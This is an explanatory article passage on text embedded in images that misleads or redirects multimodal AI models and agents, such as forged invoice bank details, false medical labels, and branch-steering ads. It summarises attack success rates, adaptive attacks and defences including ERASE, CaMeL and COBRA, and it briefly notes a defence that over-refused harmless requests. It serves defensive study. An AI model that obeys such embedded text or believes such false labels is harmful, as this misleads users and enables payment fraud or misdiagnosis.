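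Pictionary does not protect a scan, a photograph or a screenshot. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, explaining that the attacker's text is already in an image, where the defence would have put it. For most of the X-rays, slides and photographed invoices in earlier sections, the only protection is whatever resistance the model already has to obeying printed text.

### Slow to obey, quick to believe

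Models showed this reluctance in Zhang and colleagues' conflict test, where following the printed instruction meant disobeying the typed one. In the medical experiments, a single false word on a skin photograph eliminated almost all of the models' correct answers. The results differ because the user had asked for a diagnosis and the false word supplied one, so a model could do what the user wanted by repeating it.

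An instruction hierarchy doesn't resolve the second case, because it ranks instructions and the label isn't an instruction. A model can therefore readily believe embedded text even if it rarely obeys it.

In Pictionary, Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness by asking three factual questions about each document. When the text was drawn as a picture, the Claude and GPT models answered all three correctly at least 98.7% of the time. An answer counted as correct if it matched the document, so if a fraudster had changed a number there, the false number would have been the correct answer.

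Experiments with false typed statements show how strong a model's tendency to believe text can be. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about pictures that they could otherwise answer. Their performance fell by 48.2% on average when the question included misinformation that contradicted the picture. Some of that fall may reflect deference to the user, who had apparently made the false statement, rather than belief.

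*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) avoids this problem by putting the statement at the start of the model's own written reasoning, where it looks like an intermediate step that the model can check against the picture and has not been asked to accept. The experiment uses a true, a neutral and a false statement about the same picture to separate the effect of the falsehood from the effect of adding any statement. According to the subtitle, the models trust what they wrote over what they see. A model that starts its reasoning by copying out a false label could therefore treat the label as its own observation.

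Models still obey some printed commands, as the experiments with overlooked cancers showed. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a model will readily follow a printed instruction when no typed one competes with it. When a user types only "deal with this letter", the agent has almost no typed instruction to compete with a command printed in the letter.

### Learning from a blanked copy

ERASE, introduced by Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, trains a model to answer as if the injected text were not there. It uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, never changes. The other, the student, learns as follows:

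1. Software takes a picture with an injected block of text and makes a second version in which the block is plain white. The rest of the picture is the same.
2. The student sees the version with the injected text and writes an answer to the user's question.
3. At each point in that answer, the teacher sees the blanked version and calculates how probable each possible next token is, given what the student has written so far.
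4. Training adjusts the student to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is at step *t*

ℓₜ = Σᵥ *P*ₜ(*v*) log [*P*ₜ(*v*) / *Q*ₜ(*v*)]

where *v* runs over all possible next tokens, *P*ₜ(*v*) is the teacher's probability for *v* and *Q*ₜ(*v*) is the student's. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The total loss is the average of ℓₜ over all the steps and all the training examples.

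Suppose that the user asks what is on a table. The teacher gives "cup" a probability of 90% and "plate" 10%, while the student, influenced by the injected text, gives them 30% and 70%. With natural logarithms, the loss is

0.9 log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79

If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, the loss falls to about 0.04. The loss is zero when the two copies agree exactly, so at the start of training, steps where the injected text makes no difference don't push the student to change. After training, the student works alone, and nobody has to find or blank the injected text.

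Hong and colleagues compared ERASE with several other defences, including ARGUS and Meta-SecAlign, which work quite differently. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier could be used to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model was following the user's instruction or an injected one, with almost 100% accuracy in most layers. ARGUS uses such classifiers to detect an injection, then adds a list of numbers to the internal activity to shift it towards following the user. If the answer still appears to follow the injection, ARGUS replaces it with a refusal. Meta-SecAlign instead retrains the model with pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows the injection.

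The table gives the image results for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the smaller of the two models tested. The first three columns come from 1,000 test pictures. The last column comes from 100 other pictures and shows how often blanking the injected block changed the model's most probable next token.

| Defence | Correct without injected text | Correct with injected text | Followed the command, at least partly | Next tokens changed by blanking |
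|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 42.6% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| ARGUS | 51.7% | 49.8% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 51.1% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ERASE | 52.0% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The first row shows why attack success rates, which count only obeyed commands, can understate the damage. Without a defence, the injected text lowered the model's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, yet the model obeyed the command in under 5% of cases. Even if every obeyed command had replaced a correct answer, 4.3 points of the loss, about half, would remain. Some of the injected text therefore led to wrong answers even though the model didn't obey it.

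The last column shows a similar effect in ARGUS, which stopped the model from obeying any of the commands, but the injected block still changed about one in eleven of the model's next tokens.

ERASE had the highest accuracy on attacked pictures, though with 1,000 pictures, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Chance could also explain why ERASE did better with the injected text than without it. SecOPD, a similar method that Peng and colleagues designed for attacks in typed text, also stopped the model from obeying any injected commands and scored 51.7% on the attacked pictures.

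### What did the model learn?

In all the training pictures for ERASE, the injected text was a strip of black writing on white attached to the edge of the picture. The strip never covered any of the original picture or helped to answer the question. A model could therefore do as well by learning to ignore white strips with black writing as by learning to recognise commands that conflict with the user's request.

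Hong and colleagues also tested the model on new commands, replacing the original test command, which was to write a string of random letters, with 75 others in 15 categories, such as changing the language of the answer or adding an advertisement. ERASE still obeyed almost none of them, and its accuracy on the attacked pictures was 51.5%. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just memorised the wording of the training commands. But the new commands were in the same kind of strip and introduced by the same sentence, so the test doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

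The training method favours the simpler explanation. The teacher never sees the words in the strip, and the student is always trained to match the teacher's answer. If the user asked "What is written at the top of this picture?", the teacher would see a blank strip, and the student would learn to reply that nothing is written there. A model that couldn't see the strip at all would also get the near-zero figure in the last column of the table. Ignoring such a strip could be a problem for a hospital, because the edge of a scan is a natural place for the patient's name or the scale.

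OCRBench scores show that training with ERASE did not destroy the model's ability to read. The original model scored 81.9%, the version trained with ERASE on images 79.1%, and the Meta-SecAlign version 82.3%. Switching off CLIP's text-reading heads, by contrast, badly damaged the ability to read. ARGUS scored only 63.8%, largely because it refused many harmless requests. Its image version also rejected 83% of the model's answers to ordinary school mathematics problems.

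These scores don't show whether the model still reads text in the kinds of places where attacks appeared during training. A model could ignore every white strip and lose very little on a general reading test if few of the test pictures have one. OCRBench questions are also directly about text, so they don't test whether a model would notice a side marker or a "void" stamp that the user hadn't mentioned.

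A better test would put useful text in the same strips. Some pictures would have a caption the model needs to answer the question, some a command, and some both on adjacent lines. A model that had learned to separate commands from information would use the caption every time and never obey the command. If it had learned to ignore the strips instead, it would fail whenever it needed the caption. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that injected text may be mixed with content the user needs, so blanking the injected text would remove that content too.

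### Training on labels that are sometimes false

To learn when to believe a label, a model needs examples in which the same label is sometimes true and sometimes false. Two existing methods make the use of text depend on the task, but not on whether the text is true. Waseda and colleagues used their paired scenes to train a defence that reads text for some questions and ignores it for others. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes a typed instruction and represents either the object in a picture or the words written on it, so someone must know in advance which to ask for.

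For side markers, a set of training examples might look like this:

| X-ray | Marker | Answer to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right knee | R | Right knee; the marker and the bones agree |
| Left knee | R | The marker reads R, but the bones look like a left knee, so someone should check |
| Knee too blurred to tell | R | The marker reads R, and the image can't confirm it |
| Left knee | None | Left knee, judging by the bones |

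The developer should give credit for the first two rows only as a pair, because a model that always repeats the marker would otherwise get half the credit. The third row prevents the model from succeeding by ignoring markers. The same software should draw the true and false markers, in the same positions and styles, or the model may learn to detect the editing instead of comparing the marker with the bones.

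The share of false labels in the training set also affects what the model learns. Suppose a model judges the side correctly from the bones 90% of the time. If half of the training markers are false, then by the formula from the medical section, the marker is right in only 10% of the cases where it disagrees with the model's own reading, so the model learns to overrule it. But in Quinsten and colleagues' collection, about 99.6% of the markers were correct. At that rate, the marker is right in about 97% of disagreements, and a model that had learned to overrule it would usually be wrong to do so. Rewarding the model for reporting the disagreement partly avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to decide which is right. A hospital can then decide how thoroughly to check the reports.

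An experiment on a related failure suggests that paired examples can work. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed (2026) trained models not to answer questions when the picture doesn't support an answer, by contrasting the correct picture for a question with incorrect ones. Across 15 combinations of model and training run, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The improvement came from the mismatched pictures, not from general training in refusing. However, one model also declined to answer for 3.5–25% of valid pictures, depending on the training run. Training on false labels could similarly lead a model to question correct ones.

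Paired training can only teach a model to use evidence that it has. The bones in an X-ray give some evidence of whether a side marker is correct, but nothing else on an invoice shows whether the account number belongs to the supplier. Every account number therefore belongs in the third row of the table, where training can at most produce a model that reports the number as printed on the invoice without confirming that it is the supplier's.

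### Attackers who adjust to the defence

All these results depend on how hard the attacker tries. An adaptive attacker knows or guesses the defence, tests different attacks against it and keeps the ones that work. According to Zhang and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that such attackers could break a wide range of defences that had looked effective against fixed sets of attacks.

In Pictionary's results for GPT-5.4 mini, with the same defence and document test throughout, attacks succeeded more often when more effort went into finding them. Seven fixed attacks never succeeded. Three newer attacks, found by an AI agent, succeeded in 3.6% of cases, and the full pool of attacks found by automated search succeeded in 17.8%.

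In a second test, on banking tasks, Zhang and colleagues also paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of attacks. The experts could see the model's responses and actions. They submitted 2,894 attacks, and 386 worked against at least one model, with text or pictures. The table combines their attacks with the automated ones and counts a case as lost if any attack succeeded.

| Model | Outside content as text | Outside content as pictures |
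|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Pictionary helped Claude Haiku 4.5 most and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite hardly at all. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the improvement was about one case out of just over 40, which could easily be chance. Those two models were already much harder to attack through text, which suggests that better models and training had protected them more than the change of format did.

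Attacks on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also succeeded more often when they were adapted to images. On the document test, automated attacks developed against typed text succeeded in 14.3% of cases after software converted them to images, while attacks developed against the images succeeded in 56.1%. A company that tested the defence only with the first kind would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about four.

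Hong and colleagues didn't test ERASE against adaptive attackers. Zero successes on 1,000 pictures suggest a true success rate below about 0.3%, but only for attacks like those tested. If the model has learned to ignore strips, its resistance may not extend to text elsewhere in the picture.

Training a model not to obey embedded commands doesn't counter false claims, so an attacker who uses false claims has less to adapt to. The most successful emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests typically relied on a false claim that the user had agreed, and that claim would still be legible if the email were turned into an image.

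## How should a workflow use text it cannot verify?

An organisation can use text it cannot verify, as long as that text alone cannot cause an expensive or irreversible action. An unverified account number can prompt a call to the supplier, but the organisation should not send money on the basis of that number alone. In tests, restricting an agent's actions has worked best against false claims. Human review, the usual fallback, catches fewer errors than people might expect.

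### Transcribe, judge, act

The study by Chang and colleagues with the three "TURN RIGHT" road scenes also tested whether agents could use helpful text and resist misleading text. Seven models each controlled two kinds of agent, one that edited pictures (250 cases) and one that planned a household robot's movements (100 cases). The user might ask the picture editor to turn someone's hair pink, while text in the corner of the picture either prohibited editing or gave a different instruction, such as cropping. The user might ask the robot to put a credit card on a shelf, while the text warned of wet paint or instructed the robot to throw the card away. The researchers counted a text as followed if the agent's plan was closer to what the text called for than to the user's request.

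Most of the models could read more than 80% of the texts, but most rarely acted on the helpful ones. Chang and colleagues' remedy splits the work into three model calls:

1. The first call transcribes all the words and symbols in the picture, without looking for attacks.
2. The second call receives the transcript, the user's request and safety rules for that kind of task. It labels the text helpful or misleading.
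3. The third call writes the plan. If the label is "helpful", it works from the embedded text and does not see the user's request. If the label is "misleading", it follows the user and ignores the text.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of helpful texts that the agent followed, then the percentage of misleading texts that it followed. An ideal agent would score 100 / 0.

| Model | No defence | Transcribing only | Judging only | All three steps |
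|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 8.0 | 70.7 / 2.4 | 97.0 / 1.8 | 99.0 / 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.7 / 0.0 | 21.3 / 3.5 | 66.0 / 2.9 | 97.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3 / 5.5 | 52.0 / 36.0 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 100.0 / 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 / 11.5 | 28.3 / 29.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 98.0 / 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.0 / 1.5 | 1.7 / 5.8 | 70.7 / 3.1 | 90.0 / 0.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5.0 / 3.0 | 0.1 / 6.0 | 4.0 / 6.0 | 91.0 / 2.3 |
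| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 3.0 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 4.0 | 1.7 / 2.0 | 38.0 / 0.0 |

Transcribing alone made six of the seven models more likely to follow misleading text. Chang and colleagues write that this step moderately suppresses misleading behaviour, but in their figures it does so only for GPT-4o. The other six probably got worse because transcription turns words in a picture into typed text, which influenced models much more in the Pictionary experiments. A company that adds OCR to an agent but no judging step could make the agent easier to attack.

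Judging without a separate transcript made Gemini and Claude ignore nearly everything. With all three steps, every model except DeepSeek followed at least 90% of the helpful texts. DeepSeek's judging call labelled only 71% of the texts correctly, so the method seems to need a fairly capable model.

The researchers also tried a blanket filter that removed any embedded instruction or warning it found in images given to the GPT-4o picture editor. It stopped every misleading text and every helpful one, in all seven styles of wording. In the same test, the three-step method let through at most 5.3% of the misleading texts and kept at least 80.7% of the helpful ones. The three-step method did much worse against invisible pixel changes that the researchers had tuned to one model, Qwen, and the agent still followed 34–56% of those misleading goals.

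### What a forged warning would do

The judging call has no evidence of who wrote the text. In the picture-editing cases, both kinds of helpful text were prohibitions, and every misleading text was an instruction to do something. A call that labelled only prohibitions "helpful" would have scored perfectly. The robot's helpful texts were warnings too. The results therefore show that models can distinguish a warning from an unrelated command, but they don't show whether models can distinguish a true warning from a false one.

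A forged warning could do a lot of damage in this design, because text labelled "helpful" replaces the user's request. A fake "road closed" board would stop a car, and a fake "void" stamp would leave a real debt unpaid. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could exploit official-sounding wording.

As with the notice on the microwave, obeying a doubtful warning can still be sensible. Let *q* be the chance that the warning is genuine, *H* the harm from ignoring a genuine warning and *D* the harm from stopping for a false one. Stopping does less harm on average if

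*q* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If ignoring a genuine warning is 20 times as harmful as stopping unnecessarily, the agent should stop whenever the warning has more than about a 5% chance of being genuine. For a notice on a medical device, stopping unnecessarily might be as harmful as ignoring a genuine warning, and the threshold would rise to 50%. In a safer version of the third step, the agent would respond to a warning by pausing the task, keeping the user's request, and showing the user the warning. A forged warning would then cause a delay and a question for the user.

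The rest of an image can sometimes show that text in it is false. In one demonstration, someone had added "Safe to land" to a rooftop in an image used to choose where a drone should land. The unprotected agent chose that roof, although there were people on it. The three-step system rejected the text because the image showed people there.

Three calls also take longer than one. Chang and colleagues note that the delay could matter for a moving car, but a few extra seconds don't matter for an invoice due in a month.

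### Read the picture before the label

If a model finishes reading an image before it sees a label, the label can't influence that reading. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this order on pictures of unusual things, each with a false text. In their method, one model call describes the picture without the text. A second call receives the text and the description, and answers the question.

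GPT-5.1 answered 7.9% of the questions correctly when it received everything at once and 84.2% with this method. Most of the gain came from splitting the work into two calls, which raised the score to 63.7% even when both calls could see the text. Withholding the text from the first call added about 20 points. The blind description alone scored 49.7%, so the second call also helped.

These figures cover only false text. Some models did better when they had the text from the start, and the ranking of the methods changed when a different model wrote the false texts.

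The order may matter more in medicine, where a report can greatly reduce the image's influence. In *ModaLens* (2026), changing the image altered one model's answer in 19.0% of cases without a report, but in only 3.2% with one. Restrepo and colleagues found the same imbalance when they swapped reports and X-rays.

Forensic laboratories face the same problem with human examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. One remedy is linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner receives information. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting.

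*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) recounts that the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach after wrongly identifying a man named Mayfield from a fingerprint. An official review had found that circular reasoning contributed to the mistake.

In a mathematical model by Bill Thompson, irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker matches and can markedly increase wrongful convictions. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* uses this model to answer the objection that context makes examiners more accurate. That answer doesn't apply to relevant information, such as a pathologist's pen mark. Sequential unmasking delays relevant information, so the examiner or AI model can still use it.

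Reading the picture first helps only if the picture contains independent evidence, as it does for a tumour stage but not for an account number.

### Keep each value with its source

Instead of using a plain transcript, which mixes everything on a page together, a workflow can copy each value into a fixed field and record where it came from, such as "account number, printed on page 1 of an email attachment, unverified". An account field that accepts only digits can't hold an embedded command, though the account number could still belong to a fraudster.

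The model should not write the source labels, because injected text could cause it to write false ones. In *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), separate software records each value and its source, and an agent's own statement about a source can't determine whether an action goes ahead. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) attaches the source label when software decodes an image, so text from the image is labeled from the start.

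The label also has to carry over to later steps. *Kairos* (2026) treats any combination of a trusted value and an untrusted one as untrusted. An assistant's summary of an invoice would therefore keep the label "unverified", which would warn the employee in Barracuda's example.

Under this rule, nearly everything an agent produces eventually becomes untrusted, so the workflow needs exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "endorsement", in which a policy lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for one defined purpose. A valid digital signature or a successful record check could justify endorsing a value.

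### Check the claim somewhere else

A record check compares a claim with information that the person making the claim could not have changed. For an account number, that information is the company's own supplier list, and for a side marker it could be the doctor's order. The Wells Fargo client's telephone call was not such a check, because the fraudster had supplied the phone number.

Calling the supplier to check an invoice costs little compared with the possible loss. The fake invoice in the October 2026 campaign was for about $88,000. If a call costs $20 in staff time and always exposes a fraud, it is worthwhile when more than one in 4,400 requests of that size is fraudulent.

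Record checks fail when there is no record, as with a new supplier, or when the record is out of date. An attacker may also change the record before sending the invoice, so changes to the record need their own check.

### Limit what unverified text can cause

CaMeL is a defence that uses two language models. One plans the agent's sequence of actions from the user's request alone and never sees outside content, while the other reads that content but can't use tools. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), ordinary software then tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every action. This can stop an agent from sending private data to an address that an attacker has altered. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the method leaves the model unchanged, so a company can use it with a model it can't retrain.

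*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested models with CaMeL on all 105 attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools. Every model resisted every attack, even with the policy checks switched off, which suggests that the attacks mostly tried to add new actions. A false account number changes the details of a payment already in the plan without adding an action.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that work from screenshots. The planner must prepare for screens it will never see, so its plans average about 40 branches, such as "if a cookie notice is visible, close it". Attackers can't add a step to the plan, but they can choose which branch the agent follows by changing what appears on the screen. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click it. An attacker could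 similarly exploit the branch "if the supplier's details are correct, pay" if a model checks those details by reading the invoice.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering and try to prevent it with a system called COBRA. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, COBRA sets limits on each branch, including which sites it may contact and which values it may send. Ordinary software then checks every outgoing request against those limits. If the task needs a sensitive value that neither the user nor an approved source has supplied, COBRA asks the user for it.

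On 74 shared attack setups, attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL, which ran without extra policies on data. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full test. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 87.4% of the attacks succeeded. In 138 runs without an attack, COBRA wrongly blocked legitimate actions in 4.

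The results on missing values are the most relevant to invoices. In 11 tasks, COBRA asked the user for a value such as a delivery address. When the simulated user supplied it, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 tasks when there was no attack, and none of the 11 attacks succeeded. When the user told it to use the record on file, no attack succeeded, but COBRA stopped without completing any of the tasks. A company would want COBRA to be able to use the record on file, since looking up a supplier's record is the natural way to pay an invoice.

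Planning blind also makes agents less capable. On 361 everyday computer tasks, an ordinary agent running on Sonnet 5 completed 51.0%, while COBRA with the same model completed 38.8%. COBRA's planner can also set the wrong limits. In a check of 30 cases, it set them correctly in 28, too strictly in one and too loosely in the other. Zingrillo and colleagues add that COBRA can't enforce a price limit if the price appears on the screen but not in the request the agent sends.

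Some actions don't need such strict limits. *Kairos* notes that a summary of an email has to contain the email's text. Its policy approves some actions, forbids others and passes the rest on for a further decision. An organisation could use the same three groups by letting unverified text appear in a summary, barring it from changing bank details, and having a person decide whether to make a payment that depends on it.

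### How well do people catch errors?

A confident wrong answer can mislead a reviewer too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
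|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that review by a radiologist is a weak safeguard if the radiologist sees the AI's answer first. They don't predict what would happen in a real clinic, because the AI system was fictitious and its error rate was high.

Real AI support can also make reviewers faster and less thorough. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. The radiologists cleared more healthy patients but found 7% fewer of the cancers. The test set had far more cancers than ordinary screening would have.

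*Biased and Biasing* argues that a second forensic examiner who knows the first one's conclusion is not an independent check. In 2024 an Oregon court excluded testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified a result, because that examiner already knew the first one's result. Someone reviewing a disputed label should likewise record an opinion before seeing the label or the model's answer. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, so an organisation can do it for only a small share of cases.

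### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose a company receives a £9,600 invoice from a supplier it has used for years. A stamp on the page says the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The finance manager has asked an agent to pay the day's invoices.

1. Software compares the visible page with the text layer and looks for a digital signature. It finds no hidden text and no signature, which is normal for this supplier.
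2. A model copies the supplier's name, the invoice number, the total and the account number into fixed fields. Software marks all four as unverified.
3. Software compares the fields with the company's records. Nobody has paid this invoice before, and the total matches the order. The account number differs from the one on file.
4. The payment software refuses to use the new account, because only the finance team can change a supplier's record. It sends the invoice to a clerk.
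5. The clerk calls the supplier on a number that the company held before the invoice arrived. The clerk asks whether the invoice is genuine and which account the supplier uses, without reading out the new number.
6. If the supplier gives the new number, a second member of the finance team updates the record and the company pays. If the supplier knows nothing about the change, the company keeps the old account on file and reports the fraud.

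A filter such as QuISE or AlignSentinel would add little here, because the stamp is relevant to the task and doesn't conflict with it.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, judge, act | A command unrelated to paying the invoice | A false account number | Two extra model calls |
| Fields with sources | A sentence in a field meant for digits | A false number in the right format | Setting up the fields and labels |
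| Record check | Any account that differs from the one on file | A record that the fraudster has already changed | Keeping the records up to date |
| Limit on payments | Payment to any account not on file | An inflated bill from the real supplier | Delay when a supplier really changes banks |
| Call to the supplier | A change that the supplier never requested | A dishonest employee at the supplier | Staff time |

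The record check and the payment limit provide most of the protection. Neither depends on a model deciding whether the stamp is true, so better wording on the stamp wouldn't help the fraudster.

### A pen mark that contradicts the tissue

Suppose a pathology slide shows a bowel tumour with "T2" written beside it in pen. T2 means the tumour has grown into the muscle of the bowel wall, but on this slide it has grown through the outer surface of the bowel, which makes it T4.

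Software first makes a copy of the image without the ink. *SliDL*, for example, can sort the small squares of a slide into tissue, background and artefacts such as pen marks, so researchers can remove the marked squares. But Clusmann and colleagues found that 44.7% of marked slides had marks around regions of tissue, where removing the ink could also remove part of the tumour. Cropping can also leave ink behind, as it did on some slides in *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma*.

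The model reads the copy, and software stores its answer, "T4", before a second call receives the label. The second call reports that the answer and the label conflict, without deciding which is correct. Software uses the case number to check whether the slide and the label belong to the same patient. A pathologist then examines the tissue and records a stage, and only afterwards sees the pen mark and the model's answer.

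A tumour's stage depends on the deepest point it reaches, so a slide showing T4 growth rules out a "T2" label for the same tumour. A slide showing only shallow growth doesn't rule out a "T4" label, because another slide might show the deepest part. For a mutation written on a thyroid slide, the pathologist should instead check the laboratory's test result.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
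|---|---|---|---|
| Reading without the ink | A label that the tissue contradicts | A false label that matches the model's own mistake | An extra call, and many false alarms from a weak model |
| Record check | A slide or label from another patient | A mistake that someone copied from the record onto the slide | Access to the laboratory's system |
| Blind review | A wrong label or a wrong model answer | Tissue that is hard for anyone to stage | A full reading by a pathologist |
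| Letting the model write drafts only | A wrong stage that would otherwise go straight into the report | A reviewer who approves the draft without looking | No automatic reports |

The number of false alarms depends mostly on how well the model reads tissue. In the earlier example of a department with 10,000 slides, about 1,205 had genuine readable pen marks. Suppose all of these gave a correct tumour stage. The 2024 models that Clusmann and colleagues tested were right about the stage 52% of the time without a label, so they would disagree with about

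0.48 × 1,205 ≈ 578

correct labels, in order to find the two false ones in the example. A model with 95% accuracy would disagree with about 60. The department could reasonably ask pathologists to review 60 slides blind, but 578 would probably be too many. With a weaker model, it would do better to keep the pathologist's reading as the main one and use the model only as a second opinion.

### Regulators, standards and professional advice

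In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support secure agents that can work together. Chang and colleagues cite it as an example of the system-level rules they think agents need once they act in the physical world. The announcement started a programme of work and did not set a rule about text in images.

Akbasli and colleagues recommend more specific safeguards before a hospital uses a vision-language model in radiology: input handling that accounts for readable text in images, controls on where that text came from, and mandatory human verification. These recommendations come from researchers and have no legal force.

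Professional advice focuses on the human reviewer. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that people may rely too much on an AI system or reject its correct advice. It also questions whether a person and an AI system will reliably catch each other's mistakes.

US rules require labels on mammograms, so a hospital that wanted to hide those labels from a model would have to remove them from a separate copy.
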